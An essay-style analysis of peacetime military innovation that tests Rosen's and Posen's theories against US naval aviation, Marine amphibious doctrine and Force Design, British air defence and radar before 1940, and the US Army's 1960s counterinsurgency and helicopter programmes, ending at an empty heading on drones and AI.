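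Moffett may not have been essential. Jelonek lists other officers who could have replaced him within a few years, including Reeves, King and Towers, and notes that naval aviation didn't falter after his death. If Moffett was replaceable, that would support Rosen's theory, which depends on a group of respected insiders rather than one gifted man. But Jelonek's argument rests on a guess about what would have happened without Moffett. Van Tol thinks Moffett's long tenure mattered a great deal because it gave him credibility with Congress and let him protect innovators such as Reeves.

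### How long a new cohort takes to reach the top

Moffett's career gives a rough measure of how slowly a navy renews its leadership. He graduated from the academy in 1890 and became a rear admiral 31 years later, in 1921, when he was about 51. A 1921 graduate who spent two years at sea before flight training and rose at the same pace would have started to fly in 1923 and become a rear admiral in 1952.

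A second estimate starts from officers who were already flying. Jelonek reckons that a junior aviator in 1921 would not be eligible for captain until about 1941. Moffett was still a commander in 1914 and was a captain by 1918, so he spent between three and seven years as a captain before becoming an admiral. Adding those years to 1941 puts the first batch of admirals between 1944 and 1948. This is earlier than the first estimate because these aviators had already served for some time by 1921. War also speeds up promotion, so some of them rose faster. But on either estimate, a navy that started training pilots in earnest in 1921 could not expect many of them to be admirals when Japan attacked in December 1941.

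Moffett's course shortened the wait by about twenty years, since a captain who qualified as an observer was perhaps three to seven years from flag rank (the rank of admiral). Individual careers fit the estimate fairly well. Towers learned to fly in 1911 and became a rear admiral 28 years later, in 1939, while King earned his wings in 1927 and became a rear admiral six years later, in 1933. The drawback was that the Navy's first aviation admirals had spent most of their careers in ships that carried no aircraft.

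These numbers matter for the argument with Posen because governments seldom get 25 years' warning of a war. Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931, ten years before it attacked the United States, and Hitler took power six years before he invaded Poland. Politicians who wait for a clear threat can still buy equipment and convert some existing senior officers, but they have no time to develop a new generation of them.

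### The Royal Navy

Britain led the world in carriers at the end of the First World War. But in 1918 the government merged the army's and navy's flying services into the Royal Air Force, and the experienced naval aviators moved to the new service. The officers who might have become British equivalents of Moffett and Reeves, van Tol writes, "now wore air force blue". From then on, a young man who wanted to fly joined the RAF, where advancement depended on believing in the strategic bomber. Those who flew over the sea were not usually promoted quickly. Even after Britain set up the Fleet Air Arm for the aircraft that flew from its ships, flying remained separate from the shipboard duties that led to high command.

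This contrast supports Rosen's theory, because Britain had the ideas and the ships but not the careers for pilots. But other differences could have held back British carrier aviation even if pilots had become admirals. The Royal Navy had early carriers that held few aircraft and that it couldn't afford to replace. The RAF controlled the buying of aircraft and opposed larger carrier air groups. The navy also had no equivalent of the US Naval War College, where officers could test a senior officer's opinion against evidence. And since a civilian government created the RAF, British politicians, like French ones, unintentionally shaped one of their armed services.

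Japan is harder for Rosen to explain. Daniels argues in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* that the Japanese navy failed to develop officers with aviation experience and that its hierarchy valued the battleship too highly. Yet the navy attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers operating together, more than the US Navy had ever used as a single force. If Daniels is right about careers, a navy can build an excellent carrier force for the opening of a war without giving its aviators much of a path to senior rank. Rosen's warning that his theory might not apply to Japan looks wise, but it also leaves fewer cases that could prove him wrong.

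### The Marines and the defended beach

At the start of the twentieth century the US Marine Corps guarded warships and naval bases and fought small wars in the Caribbean and Central America. The new American commitments in the Pacific gave it another possible job, because a fleet crossing the ocean to fight Japan would need island bases on the way. In 1921 Earl Ellis, a Marine staff officer, wrote a plan for seizing such bases in the Marshall and Caroline Islands, which Japan held. He predicted that Japan would start the war and worked out what kinds of troops the landings would need. General John Lejeune, who headed the Corps as commandant, approved the plan.

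The plan was a theory of victory, but an unpopular one. The Allied landings at Gallipoli in 1915 had failed, and Schultz (2020), in *The Operational Warfare Revolution*, notes that many professionals between the wars dismissed the idea of landing against modern defences. For about twelve years the plan also had little effect on most Marines' daily work, because they were busy in Haiti and Nicaragua.

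That changed when General John Russell, then the assistant commandant, persuaded the Navy to create the Fleet Marine Force in December 1933. This standing force answered to the fleet commander, and its main task was to seize and defend bases. At about the same time, the Marine Corps Schools at Quantico suspended classes so that staff and students could write a manual. The *Tentative Manual for Landing Operations* (1934) divided an assault into problems that officers could study and rehearse, such as loading the ships, moving troops to the beach, and supporting them with naval guns and aircraft. Officers now had units to command and a subject to master. In 1934, the year Russell became commandant, Congress also replaced promotion by seniority with promotion by selection, which let the Corps advance officers for ability.

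The Marine case follows the order of Rosen's steps, with the theory in 1921 and the daily tasks and careers in 1933–34. Posen can also explain it as a service seizing a chance to expand, because the Marines were a small corps that sometimes had to justify its existence. A volume from the Marine Corps History Division (2019) calls expeditionary duty with the fleet the Corps's chief mission, and landing operations gave the Marines a large task in a Pacific war, one the Army had not already claimed. Officers who specialised in small wars lost some standing, but the Corps had no equivalent of the battleship admirals. The Marine case is therefore better evidence that officers can innovate without civilian pressure than that a new career path can overcome strong opposition inside a service.

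### Which weapons to buy

A promotion pathway helps a service only if the service has some idea of the weapons its new officers will use. Rosen treats choosing those weapons as a separate problem, made difficult mainly because nobody knows what the enemy will have in ten years, or what a new weapon will cost and how well it will work. A service could buy equipment that can do a bit of everything, but this is usually expensive. Rosen prefers to spend money on information. He thinks a service should develop several alternatives as far as prototypes, put off buying any of them in quantity, and keep the ability to expand production quickly once it knows more.

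Building prototypes before buying a fleet can save money. Suppose that one of three designs will work, nobody knows which, a prototype costs 5 and a full fleet costs 100. A service that builds all three prototypes and then buys the right fleet spends 115. If it instead buys whole fleets until it finds one that works, it will buy two fleets and spend 200 on average. The calculation assumes that prototypes reveal which design works and that no enemy attacks in the meantime, and neither assumption is safe in peacetime.

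Rosen's best case is the American guided missile programme after 1945. The services continued several projects without buying many missiles. In the 1950s designers learned to make hydrogen bombs light enough for a missile to carry, which made long-range missiles far more useful. The government could expand work on Atlas, its first intercontinental missile, because engineers had already studied the problem for years. The Navy used the same advance for its submarine-launched missile, Polaris.

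The Navy's experience with carriers also shows why early mass purchases are dangerous. In 1927 a Navy board recommended buying five small carriers of a type that turned out to be unsatisfactory. Buying them might have left the United States with the same kind of problem as Britain. Ten years later the General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the Navy on policy, opposed building carrier aircraft in large numbers because designs were going out of date quickly. But the Navy also needed aircraft to fly and to train new pilots.

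Rosen's advice to create careers in a new branch is in tension with his advice to delay purchases, because officers can't build those careers without ships or squadrons to command, and delay means fewer of both. The Navy compromised by converting an old coal ship into the *Langley* and letting a small group of officers learn on it. Money was probably a smaller obstacle than it seems, because experiments are cheap compared with fleets. The review on the publisher's page for Rosen's book also concludes that innovation is no harder in lean years than in rich ones.

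### Force Design

The Marine Corps has been attempting another large change since July 2019, when General David Berger, the new commandant, declared that it was not staffed, trained or equipped for future war. Schultz summarises Berger's reasons as an outdated operating concept, a force structure built for twentieth-century amphibious warfare, and a poor fit with the National Defense Strategy. The resulting theory of victory, first called Force Design 2030 and now called Force Design, is that small groups of Marines will spread out across islands within range of Chinese weapons, find enemy ships and help sink them with missiles.

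To pay for this, Berger announced in March 2020 that the Corps would give up all its tanks, cut its cannon artillery batteries from 21 to 5 and its infantry battalions from 24 to 21, and shrink by about 12,000 people by 2030. It would also increase its rocket artillery batteries from 7 to 21.

Most of the loudest opponents were retired Marines, including General Charles Krulak, a former commandant; General Anthony Zinni; and Jim Webb, a former secretary of the Navy. They argued that the Corps was preparing too narrowly for one enemy in one region, which would leave it less able to respond to crises elsewhere, and that it was giving up proven weapons before the replacements were ready. Rosen's theory leads one to expect resistance from an old guard, but their complaint about timing also resembles his own advice on technology, since Berger discarded existing equipment early to pay for a concept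 that no war had tested. Berger replied that the Corps could not expect extra money, so keeping the tanks would have delayed everything else.

The case is consistent with both theories. In the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's civilian leaders had told the services to concentrate on China and Russia, as Posen would expect. But the commandant chose the concept and the cuts himself, and civilians did not have to force them on him. General Eric Smith, who had earlier run the command that develops the Corps's concepts and forces, succeeded Berger in 2023 and kept Force Design going.

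By the end of 2026 the programme was more than seven years old, and the Corps had formed two littoral regiments, the new units for island fighting, in Hawaii and Okinawa. On a timetable like Moffett's, a lieutenant who joined the Hawaii regiment when it formed in 2022 would become a general in about 2050. Until then the Corps will depend on officers who trained on the older equipment. The colonels who command the littoral regiments are in much the same position as the captains who took Moffett's course at Pensacola. By Rosen's reasoning, the best sign of whether Force Design will last is how many of those colonels become generals.

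## British air defence before 1940: the case both sides claim

Unlike Force Design, British air defence has been tested in war, and both Posen and Rosen use it as evidence. In the summer of 1940 the Royal Air Force (RAF) fought off the German air force in the Battle of Britain, using radar, telephones and ground controllers to send its fighters where they were needed. Posen gives most of the credit to civilians who overrode an air force devoted to bombers, while Rosen gives it to officers who had worked on air defence since the early 1920s. Which explanation is stronger depends largely on what already existed before radar.

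### London, 1917–18

On 13 June 1917 German Gotha bombers killed 162 people in a daylight raid on London. After a public outcry the War Cabinet asked two of its members, the prime minister David Lloyd George and the South African general Jan Smuts, to examine the defences. *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, a history of British fighter defence by the RAF officer Alexander, reports that they took eight days to recommend putting one commander in charge of both the fighters and the guns. By the end of July Major General E. B. Ashmore had the job.

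Ashmore placed a belt of anti-aircraft guns 25 miles east of London, with a zone for fighters behind it. He also improved the telephone lines between his observers and his operations centre. Jordan, in *The Air Defence of Great Britain*, reports that the centre could receive word of a raid within a minute and have fighters in the air no more than five minutes later. The defences turned back two raids in August, and the Germans switched to bombing at night. On 19 May 1918 guns and fighters shot down six Gothas, and the night raids stopped.

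The system used a lot of resources for what it achieved. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* attributes less than a third of German bomber losses to it, although it had 200 fighters and 450 guns. Smuts also persuaded the Cabinet to make the merger that created the RAF.

### An air force that preferred bombers

Britain dismantled most of this after the war. By 1922 the home defence force had 24 aircraft, and London had no anti-aircraft guns or searchlights. Then Britain and France quarrelled over the peace settlement, and ministers noticed how many bombers the French had. Few people expected a war with France, but in August 1922 the government decided to form a home defence force of 23 squadrons, and in June 1923 it raised the figure to 52.

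Sir Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF for most of the 1920s, thought the only real defence was to bomb the enemy harder. He proposed 39 bomber and 13 fighter squadrons. At meetings in July 1923, four of his senior officers suggested between 14 and 20 fighter squadrons, and he settled on 17. Jordan names Air Commodore T. C. R. Higgins, who had commanded the home defence squadrons during the war, as perhaps the most prominent dissenter. So the RAF preferred bombers, but Trenchard couldn't ignore the officers who knew about air defence.

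Air Commodore John Steel and Colonel William Bartholomew of the army had already worked out a plan from Ashmore's system. They divided a fighting zone 15 miles deep into sectors, each with its own squadron. When the RAF extended the plan for the larger force, it left 35 miles between the coast and the zone, because fighters waiting on the ground needed that much warning to climb to 14,000 feet. A committee under Major General C. F. Romer added a network of observer posts across southern England. The posts telephoned their sightings to observer centres, which had direct lines to headquarters. Centres near a fighter sector could also call the sector. From 1925 a single command, Air Defence of Great Britain, ran both the bombers and the defences.

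The RAF regularly tested the system in exercises. In 1931 its fighters, waiting on the ground until controllers sent them up, intercepted 83 percent of the mock daylight raids on London and 46 percent of the night raids. These figures show that the reporting and control worked, but they are weak evidence of how many bombers the fighters would have shot down.

Bombers' speed had also doubled since 1918, according to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's home defences. Raising a bomber's speed from 100 to 200 miles an hour cuts the time it takes to cover 35 miles from 21 minutes to ten and a half. The RAF tried to hear bombers over the sea with concrete sound mirrors up to 200 feet long, but the results were disappointing. Without earlier warning it would have to keep fighters constantly in the air, which would soon exhaust the squadrons.

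In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister and former prime minister, told the public that "the bomber will always get through". Alexander calls this disingenuous given the results of the exercises. The official history is less critical of him, because nobody yet knew how to get enough warning of a raid.

### The radar trial

In late 1934 H. E. Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, proposed a committee to look for new methods of air defence. The chemist Henry Tizard chaired it, and it became known as the Tizard committee. Wimperis also asked Robert Watson-Watt of the National Physical Laboratory whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. Watson-Watt replied that they could not, but that they might reveal the aircraft's position. He had been measuring the height of an electrically charged layer of the atmosphere by sending up radio pulses and timing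 the echoes, and an aircraft might return an echo too.

The committee first met on 28 January 1935 and wanted money to pursue the idea. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who ran RAF research, asked for evidence first. According to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*, the proposed grant of £10,000 depended on a successful trial. On 26 February a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam of a BBC transmitter at Daventry while Watson-Watt's group watched a receiver about six miles away. They saw clear echoes on three of the four runs, at up to eight miles. By July an experimental station on the Suffolk coast could follow an aircraft for 25 miles, and practised observers could see echoes at 35 to 40 miles. By the end of the year the government had approved the first five stations of a planned chain of about twenty.

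RAF commanders had also been looking for a means of early warning. In October 1934, Tizard had discussed "electrical" methods at the headquarters of Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, who commanded Air Defence of Great Britain. Brooke-Popham was redesigning the defences to face Germany instead of France. Three days after Tizard's committee first met, Brooke-Popham's committee asked for scientific help with early warning.

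### Fighter Command and the Biggin Hill experiments

In 1936 the RAF divided its Air Defence of Great Britain command into Bomber Command and Fighter Command. The home force was becoming too large for one officer to command, and during an attack that officer might have had to choose between defending the country and hitting back. Dowding opened Fighter Command's headquarters at Stanmore, north-west of London, on 14 July. He had operational control of the army's guns and searchlights as well as the fighters, much as Ashmore had.

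Radar was going to show Dowding roughly where bombers were while they were still some minutes from the coast. But nobody knew how well a controller on the ground could use this to steer fighters towards a moving target. On 13 July Tizard asked the deputy chief of the air staff, Air Marshal Christopher Courtney, for experiments to find out. Courtney gave the job to Air Commodore Sholto Douglas, who wrote the next day that "we are very anxious to do all we can to help Mr Tizard". Campbell, who quotes the letter in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, is Douglas's daughter and wants him to have more of the credit, but the letter does show the air staff helping promptly.

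The experiments began on 5 August 1936 at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent. At first the bombers flew a straight course from a known point at a known height, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers began to change course at will, the controllers had to work out a new course for the fighters each time, and the delay sometimes made the fighters miss. The controllers improved with practice. By April 1937 they had, in 17 of 20 trials, brought fighters within three miles of a bomber that was changing its height, speed and course.

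The trials were few and the bombers cooperative, and three miles is close enough only when the pilot can see that far. According to Purbeck Radar, Tizard concluded that the method would work against mass raids by day. The experiments are remarkable because they had used no radar up to that point, so the RAF was learning to use radar reports before it had any. The controllers also did not need elaborate calculation, because Wing Commander E. O. Grenfell, who commanded the station, devised a way to judge the interception course by eye.

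### How the system worked

A radar station on the coast sent out pulses and timed the echoes to find an aircraft's distance. Its operators also estimated direction, height and numbers, and telephoned the results to a filter room. There, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, staff compared the raw reports of several stations before passing them to fighter controllers. The controllers decided which squadrons to send up and guided them by radio. They located the fighters from their radio transmissions, a technique the RAF had been working on since 1928.

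The radar chain covered only the approaches over the sea. Once the bombers crossed the coast, the Observer Corps, the volunteers who manned the posts of the 1920s network, tracked them by eye and ear.

All this allowed the fighters to wait on the ground. Detecting a 200-mile-an-hour bomber 40 miles out gives 12 more minutes of warning, and the Hawker Fury, a 1931 fighter, could climb to 20,000 feet in under eight minutes. Radar alone would not have been enough, because a warning that takes ten minutes to reach a pilot is of little use.

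The parts of the air defence system came together late. When Britain nearly went to war over Czechoslovakia in September 1938, Fighter Command had 29 squadrons ready to mobilise, but only five had modern aircraft, and the guns on those aircraft didn't work above 15,000 feet. Radar covered the coast only from the Wash to Dungeness. The filter room at Dowding's headquarters didn't take over until that November.

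### The Inskip decision

Sir Thomas Inskip became minister for the coordination of defence in 1936. He asked a committee, by then under Dowding, what an ideal air defence would need if supply were no obstacle. In February 1937 it answered that Britain needed 45 fighter squadrons, when the government was planning for 30.

That summer the cost of rearmament alarmed the Treasury, and the government asked Inskip to review the whole programme. Peden's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* describes how Inskip put protection against air attack and the safety of trade routes first, and help for European allies last. He reasoned that the prospect of a long war might deter Germany, because Britain could win one at sea if its economy stayed sound. The RAF therefore had to defeat a sudden "knock-out blow" in the first weeks, and didn't need to match Germany bomber for bomber. Fighters were also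 cheaper and quicker to build. The Cabinet approved his interim report on 22 December 1937, over the objections of airmen who believed in the offensive.

According to the Strategy Bridge's comparison of the German and British air forces, Inskip bought more fighters than the RAF had requested. The figures in Inskip's further report, the British Cabinet's *Defence Expenditure in Future Years* (1938), don't support this. The Air Ministry asked for 532 fighters both in its last plan before the decision and afterwards, while the bomber total fell from 1,442 to 1,350. The ministry kept enough spare fighters for about 16 weeks of war but cut the reserves for other aircraft to about nine weeks.

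The table gives the planned strength of squadrons based in Britain, excluding reserves. The figures come from the British Cabinet paper and two chapters of the official history, *Disarmament and Rearmament* and *The Eve of the War*.

| Plan | Date | Fighters | Bombers | Bombers per fighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 squadrons | 1923 | 204 | 394 | 1.9 |
| Scheme A | July 1934 | 336 | 500 | 1.5 |
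| Scheme C | May 1935 | 420 | 840 | 2.0 |
| Scheme F | February 1936 | 420 | 1,022 | 2.4 |
| Scheme J (proposed) | late 1937 | 532 | 1,442 | 2.7 |
| Scheme K (proposed) | early 1938 | 532 | 1,350 | 2.5 |
| Scheme L | spring 1938 | 608 | 1,352 | 2.2 |
| Scheme M | November 1938 | 800 | 1,360 | 1.7 |

By these numbers, the Inskip decision began a gradual shift, and the plan that followed it still had more bombers per fighter than Trenchard's force. The largest move towards fighters came after the Czech crisis, when the air minister, Sir Kingsley Wood, announced on Inskip's advice that fighters would have priority. Both men were civilians, so the later date doesn't weaken Posen's argument much, but it means the government acted decisively only when war was a year away.

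### Who supplied what

In Alexander's summary, Posen argues that the government imposed a defensive strategy on an air force that wanted to attack. Civilians started the search that led to radar when "almost nothing of any use had been done before", and then gave fighters priority from 1937. In this account, Dowding was an outsider whom the policy change put in the right place. Read this way, the case fits Posen's general theory.

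Rosen replies that the RAF had already built the warning and control network in the 1920s, with its leaders' support, and so could adopt radar quickly once scientists had produced it. *Winning the Next War* argues that the civilian decisions of 1937 sped up a change that officers had begun. The historian John Ferris goes further and argues that the RAF's long preparation made the Battle of Britain an easy victory. Alexander and Jordan largely agree with Rosen. Both published in the RAF's journal, so they may favour the service, but the plans and exercise reports they cite date from before radar.

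Most of the disagreement disappears once money, priority, technology and procedure are taken separately.

Politicians paid for a home air force when they feared France, slowed the work after the Locarno treaties of 1925 seemed to settle western Europe, and expanded the force again when Germany rearmed. In 1934 the chief of the air staff, Sir Edward Ellington, refused any fighters beyond the original 17 squadrons until the 52-squadron force was complete. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, nearly doubled the RAF's share of the new defence money while cutting the army's and navy's, and the resulting plan had 28 fighter squadrons. This increase in fighters would very probably have failed without civilians. But ministers also held air defence back in 1935, when they paid for only the first part of Brooke-Popham's new network of guns and searchlights, although the air staff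 wanted all of it.

It also took civilians to give fighters priority. The air staff still put its faith in bombers in early 1938, and nothing suggests it would have put fighters first on its own before the war. But the services didn't always follow a minister's priorities. Peden notes that when the War Office had to fit its budget to Inskip's limits, it cut anti-aircraft units by more than the expeditionary force, the opposite of what Inskip's report implied. This is the kind of formal compliance that Rosen expects.

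Technology is harder to assign to either side. Watson-Watt and Tizard were civilians, but they weren't political leaders overruling a service. An Air Ministry scientist proposed Tizard's committee, and an air marshal found the money. The eight-gun fighters also began as Air Ministry requirements, according to *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the RAF's official history. The radar trial suggests that a service can get new technology from outsiders without politicians forcing it to, provided someone inside already knows which problem needs solving.

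The procedures came mostly from officers, who had spent a decade working out where to place fighters, how to report a raid and who should give the orders. Without that work, scientists would have had to invent the control system as well as the radar in the four and a half years between the Daventry trial and the war. They might have managed it, since Tizard suggested the Biggin Hill experiments. But the experiments went quickly because the station already had controllers, radios and pilots who had practised ground control.

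Dowding fits neither theory perfectly. He was hardly a maverick when he approved the radar work, since he held one of the RAF's most senior posts, and the RAF then gave him Fighter Command. But it passed him over for its top job in 1936, and he quarrelled with the Air Ministry about the experiments at Biggin Hill. Rosen's promotion pathway is clearer in other careers. Steel and Brooke-Popham both helped design the defences and later commanded Air Defence of Great Britain, although Steel went on to lead Bomber Command. Air defence experts could reach high rank without becoming a separate group that took over the service. The case is better evidence for Rosen's claim that officers did the preparatory work than for his claim that new career paths produced the innovation.

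### The war underneath

Neither reading gives enough weight to the RAF's starting point in combat experience. Steel and Bartholomew adapted a system that had fought German bombers five years earlier, and some of the officers who resisted Trenchard had helped to run it. Ashmore, who designed that system, was appointed through civilian intervention by a War Cabinet under direct attack. The interwar RAF then spent 20 years getting better at a task it already knew how to do. Until radar arrived, this was closer to reform than to innovation.

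The RAF believed in bombing more than in air defence, though it had much less evidence that bombing worked. *Military Adaptation in War* (Murray 2009) criticises the service for failing, before the war and in its early years, to face the question of whether its bombers could find their targets, let alone hit them accurately. Under the same ministers and budgets, the same officers produced a tested defence and a largely untested offence. The air staff didn't check its bombers on its own, and civilians didn't force it to.

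## When civilians push: counterinsurgency, helicopters and AI

British ministers and RAF officers both worked on air defence, so it is hard to tell what either group would have done alone. The US Army of the early 1960s offers a cleaner comparison, because two civilians pressed it to change in different ways at almost the same time. President John F. Kennedy wanted it to prepare for counterinsurgency, which means fighting guerrillas who live among civilians and try to overthrow the government. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted it to move and fight with helicopters. The Army still has a helicopter assault division, but it discarded most of its counterinsurgency training within a few years of leaving Vietnam.

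### Kennedy and the guerrillas

President Kennedy issued 23 national security memoranda on counterinsurgency, the first of them two weeks after his inauguration in January 1961, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Coming of Counterinsurgency* (2013). *Instruments of Statecraft*, a history of American guerrilla and counter-guerrilla policy, reports that one early memorandum provided for about 3,000 more men and an extra $19 million for the Army's Special Forces. In June 1962 Kennedy told graduating cadets at West Point that guerrilla wars required "a wholly different kind of force".

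General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, said that "any good soldier can handle guerrillas". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Kennedy's military adviser largely agreed. Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, a dissertation by an Army officer, finds that Army leaders resisted counterinsurgency because they thought Soviet forces in Europe were the greater danger and feared that an army built to fight guerrillas would be small and poorly equipped. A 1962 article in the magazine *Army* suggested that such an army might have 500,000 soldiers or fewer, when the active Army had about a million.

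Kennedy declined to give Decker a second two-year term and appointed a committee to check a senior general's claim that the Army was making excellent progress. The Army responded with changes that were easy for a committee to see. In 1962 it discussed irregular war in its main manual for the first time, added classes to its schools and taught the subject to eight combat divisions. But the manual described guerrillas at some length and gave much less advice on fighting them. Much of the new mission went to the Special Forces, who numbered about 5,000 and whose original task was to train guerrillas, not defeat them. Gallo expects that whenever civilians want a change that officers don't, the service will make modest changes early to keep civilians from imposing larger ones.

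The war in Vietnam led the Army to teach much more counterinsurgency. By 1968 almost half of the basic course for new infantry lieutenants dealt with related subjects, and the staff college had raised its teaching on counterinsurgency from 92 hours to 200 in three years. Little of this survived the war. The Army cut the Special Forces from 13,000 men in 1971 to 3,000 in 1974. By 1975 the Army War College, which prepares colonels for senior command, spent two days on insurgency. In 1982 the Army withdrew its counter-guerrilla manual without replacing it, and it did not return to the subject seriously until 2006, when it was losing ground to insurgents in Iraq.

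In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen blames the Army's career structure, which never made advising foreign troops or specialising in counterinsurgency a good route to promotion, so ambitious officers had little reason to do either. The Army did start a programme to train military advisers, but after the war folded it into a new career field for regional specialists.

The Marine Corps had more experience of small wars than the Army but responded no better to Kennedy's push for counterinsurgency. Packard (2025), in *Missed Opportunities*, quotes the historian Allan Millett as saying that Kennedy's campaign "did not budge the Corps from its commitment to amphibious warfare". General Victor Krulak recalled that the Marines thought Nicaragua had taught them all about guerrillas and that they supported the president only in words.

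Presidential attention, money and the removal of a chief of staff were not enough for Kennedy to change a service that needs decades to replace its leaders. But he held office for less than three years, and his failure doesn't show what a president could achieve by pressing for eight years or by changing the promotion rules.

### McNamara and the helicopter

Generals had been promoting helicopters for years before McNamara took an interest. James Gavin, who had commanded the 82nd Airborne Division in the Second World War, argued in *Harper's* in 1954 that cavalry had lost its purpose once every soldier rode in a vehicle, because it was no longer faster than other troops. He thought helicopters could restore that advantage. *The Airborne Mafia*, a history of the Army's influential paratroop officers, reports that Gavin sent the article straight to the publisher to avoid Pentagon censorship.

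In 1955 Gavin chose Hamilton Howze as the Army's first director of aviation. Howze reran a staff college war game in which an armoured division defended Bavaria, this time with an imaginary helicopter brigade instead of the division. The brigade did the job with fewer losses. Meanwhile, Colonel Jay Vanderpool's small team in Alabama was mounting machine guns and rockets on helicopters at night and at weekends. The team had no budget and worked in secret, partly so that the Air Force would not find out. It also rewrote the 1936 horse cavalry manual, replacing "horse" with "helicopter", so that older generals would recognise the idea.

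In 1960 an Army board recommended the helicopter that became the Huey, but little happened beyond purchases. On 19 April 1962 McNamara sent the secretary of the Army two memos in which he complained of inaction and demanded a "bold new look" at mobility. He suggested officers for the study, including Howze, and wanted a report by 1 September.

Army officers wrote the orders that McNamara signed. Colonel Robert Williams, a pilot working in McNamara's office, drafted the memo with Colonel Edwin Powell and recalled that McNamara signed it almost exactly as written. So although this looks like Posen's theory in action, with an impatient minister forcing a sluggish service to change, the officers were using McNamara at least as much as he was using them.

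Howze's board included 13 generals and five senior civilians, and Army Aviation, a magazine for the branch, puts the board's total staff at 293. Most of its leading members had supported helicopters for years, so its conclusions were largely predictable. It still tested the idea, using 150 aircraft in more than 20 field trials over about 90 days. In August 1962 it recommended that five of the army's sixteen divisions be helicopter-borne.

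McNamara then slowed the officers down by approving only a single test division. The full programme would have tripled planned spending on Army aviation for the 1964 fiscal year, from $371 million to $1.12 billion, and he thought the board had neglected what the Air Force could contribute. The division trained for two years under Brigadier General Harry Kinnard and took part in an exercise with 35,000 troops across the Carolinas. McNamara announced in June 1965 that it would become a permanent part of the Army, and it was in Vietnam by September.

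The 1st Cavalry Division's first big battles in Vietnam, in the Ia Drang valley, had mixed results. Helicopters brought ammunition and carried out the wounded, but North Vietnamese troops learned to ambush likely landing sites and to fight too close for American firepower to help. The innovation lasted anyway. The 101st Airborne Division converted to helicopters from 1968, and in 1991 it flew a brigade 95 miles into Iraq.

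The evidence on careers is stronger here than in the counterinsurgency case. Rosen describes "a conscious effort" by senior officers in the 1950s to restructure careers in Army aviation, and the Army ran special flying classes that resembled Moffett's course for naval captains. Howze, a former tank commander, took a shortened flight course as a brigadier general and later commanded the 82nd Airborne Division and then a corps. John Tolson, who worked on helicopter tactics for Gavin, later commanded a helicopter division and a corps. Williams and John Norton, another officer the memo proposed for the study, were colonels when Williams drafted McNamara's memo. Both were brigadier generals by the time the Army was testing the new division, so a captain choosing a speciality in 1963 could see that working on helicopters had not hurt these officers' careers.

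These careers do not fit Rosen's theory perfectly, however. Many of the men were paratroopers as well as helicopter enthusiasts, and several were protégés of Gavin, so they might have risen anyway. Kinnard insisted on parachute-qualified commanders for his battalions and brigades, and removed a capable and popular battalion commander who lacked the qualification. The men rose through an existing elite as much as through a new branch, which probably made their rise faster, since the Army did not have to wait for young pilots to reach senior rank.

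### Did careers make the difference?

The two cases fit Rosen's account well. Civilian pressure achieved little in counterinsurgency, which offered officers no route to promotion, but it sped up the adoption of helicopters, for which senior officers had already created one. In a wider study of Army and Marine doctrine from 1945 to 2001, Gallo also concludes that civilian intervention is neither necessary nor sufficient for innovation.

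But the lack of promotions for counterinsurgency may have been a result of the Army's dislike of it. The Army wanted helicopters, which promised a larger budget and a better chance against the Soviet Union, and it did not want counterinsurgency, which seemed to threaten both. A service naturally creates careers in work it values. If so, a president who had somehow forced the Army to promote counterinsurgency specialists might still have failed.

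Special operations come closer to testing that possibility. In 1986 Congress created a separate Special Operations Command over the objections of Pentagon leaders. It gave the command its own budget and told its commander to monitor the promotion of special operations personnel. In 1987 the Army made the Special Forces a branch with its own officer careers, and in 2003 a special operations officer, Peter Schoomaker, became the Army's chief of staff. Civilians can therefore help build a route to the top of a service whose leaders are reluctant, if they write it into law. But counterinsurgency did not become a task for the whole Army, which was poorly prepared for it when it entered Iraq in 2003.

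Deborah Avant argues in *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994) that officers respond to civilian goals when they expect a reward for doing so, and that political institutions determine whether they can expect one. The British cabinet normally controls Parliament, so officers answer to a single civilian leadership. American officers answer to a president and a Congress that share control of money and appointments and often disagree, which gives a service room to resist. Avant uses this difference to explain why the British Army adapted fairly easily in the Boer War and in Malaya after 1948, while the US Army adapted reluctantly in Vietnam.

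Avant shares Rosen's interest in rewards but gives civilians more influence over them, and the special operations law supports her. The British comparison is less convincing as evidence about peacetime, because both British cases were wars, which supply feedback, and the army that fought them had long experience of policing colonies. American institutions were the same when the Army resisted Kennedy and when it welcomed McNamara's memos, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. Avant can reply that institutions had shaped the Army's preferences long before 1961, and that those preferences happened to favour helicopters.

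Harvey Sapolsky and Owen Cote, political scientists at MIT, think competition between services can push militaries to innovate, a role Posen gives to civilians. Their main example is the Navy's Polaris missile. In the mid-1950s the Air Force dominated nuclear strategy and took the largest share of the defence budget. Many admirals worried that a missile programme would take money from ships, but the Navy risked losing far more if it had no part in nuclear war. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1960. In their account, politicians don't have to write doctrine or find a maverick, as long as they are willing to give the job and the money to another service.

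The Army's record suggests that rivalry between services produces innovation only when the mission goes to the service that can do it. The Army fought hard to keep the Marines from taking over counterinsurgency, because the mission would bring more funds, men and equipment. It won by arguing that fighting on land was its business, then treated the mission as secondary. A test can show whether a missile reaches its target, but there was no easy way to check whether the Army was ready to fight guerrillas.

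Rivalry with the Air Force both helped and hindered the helicopter. Howze and others believed that the Air Force had lost interest in supporting soldiers on the ground, which strengthened the case for Army aircraft. But the Air Force also wanted to limit what the Army could fly, and the Army's official account credits McNamara with overcoming the Air Force's opposition. To end the dispute, the Army gave up armed Mohawk aeroplanes and, in 1966, its Caribou transports. Officers could not have overcome the Air Force's opposition themselves, since no general can settle a dispute between two services.

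### Drones and AI since 2025

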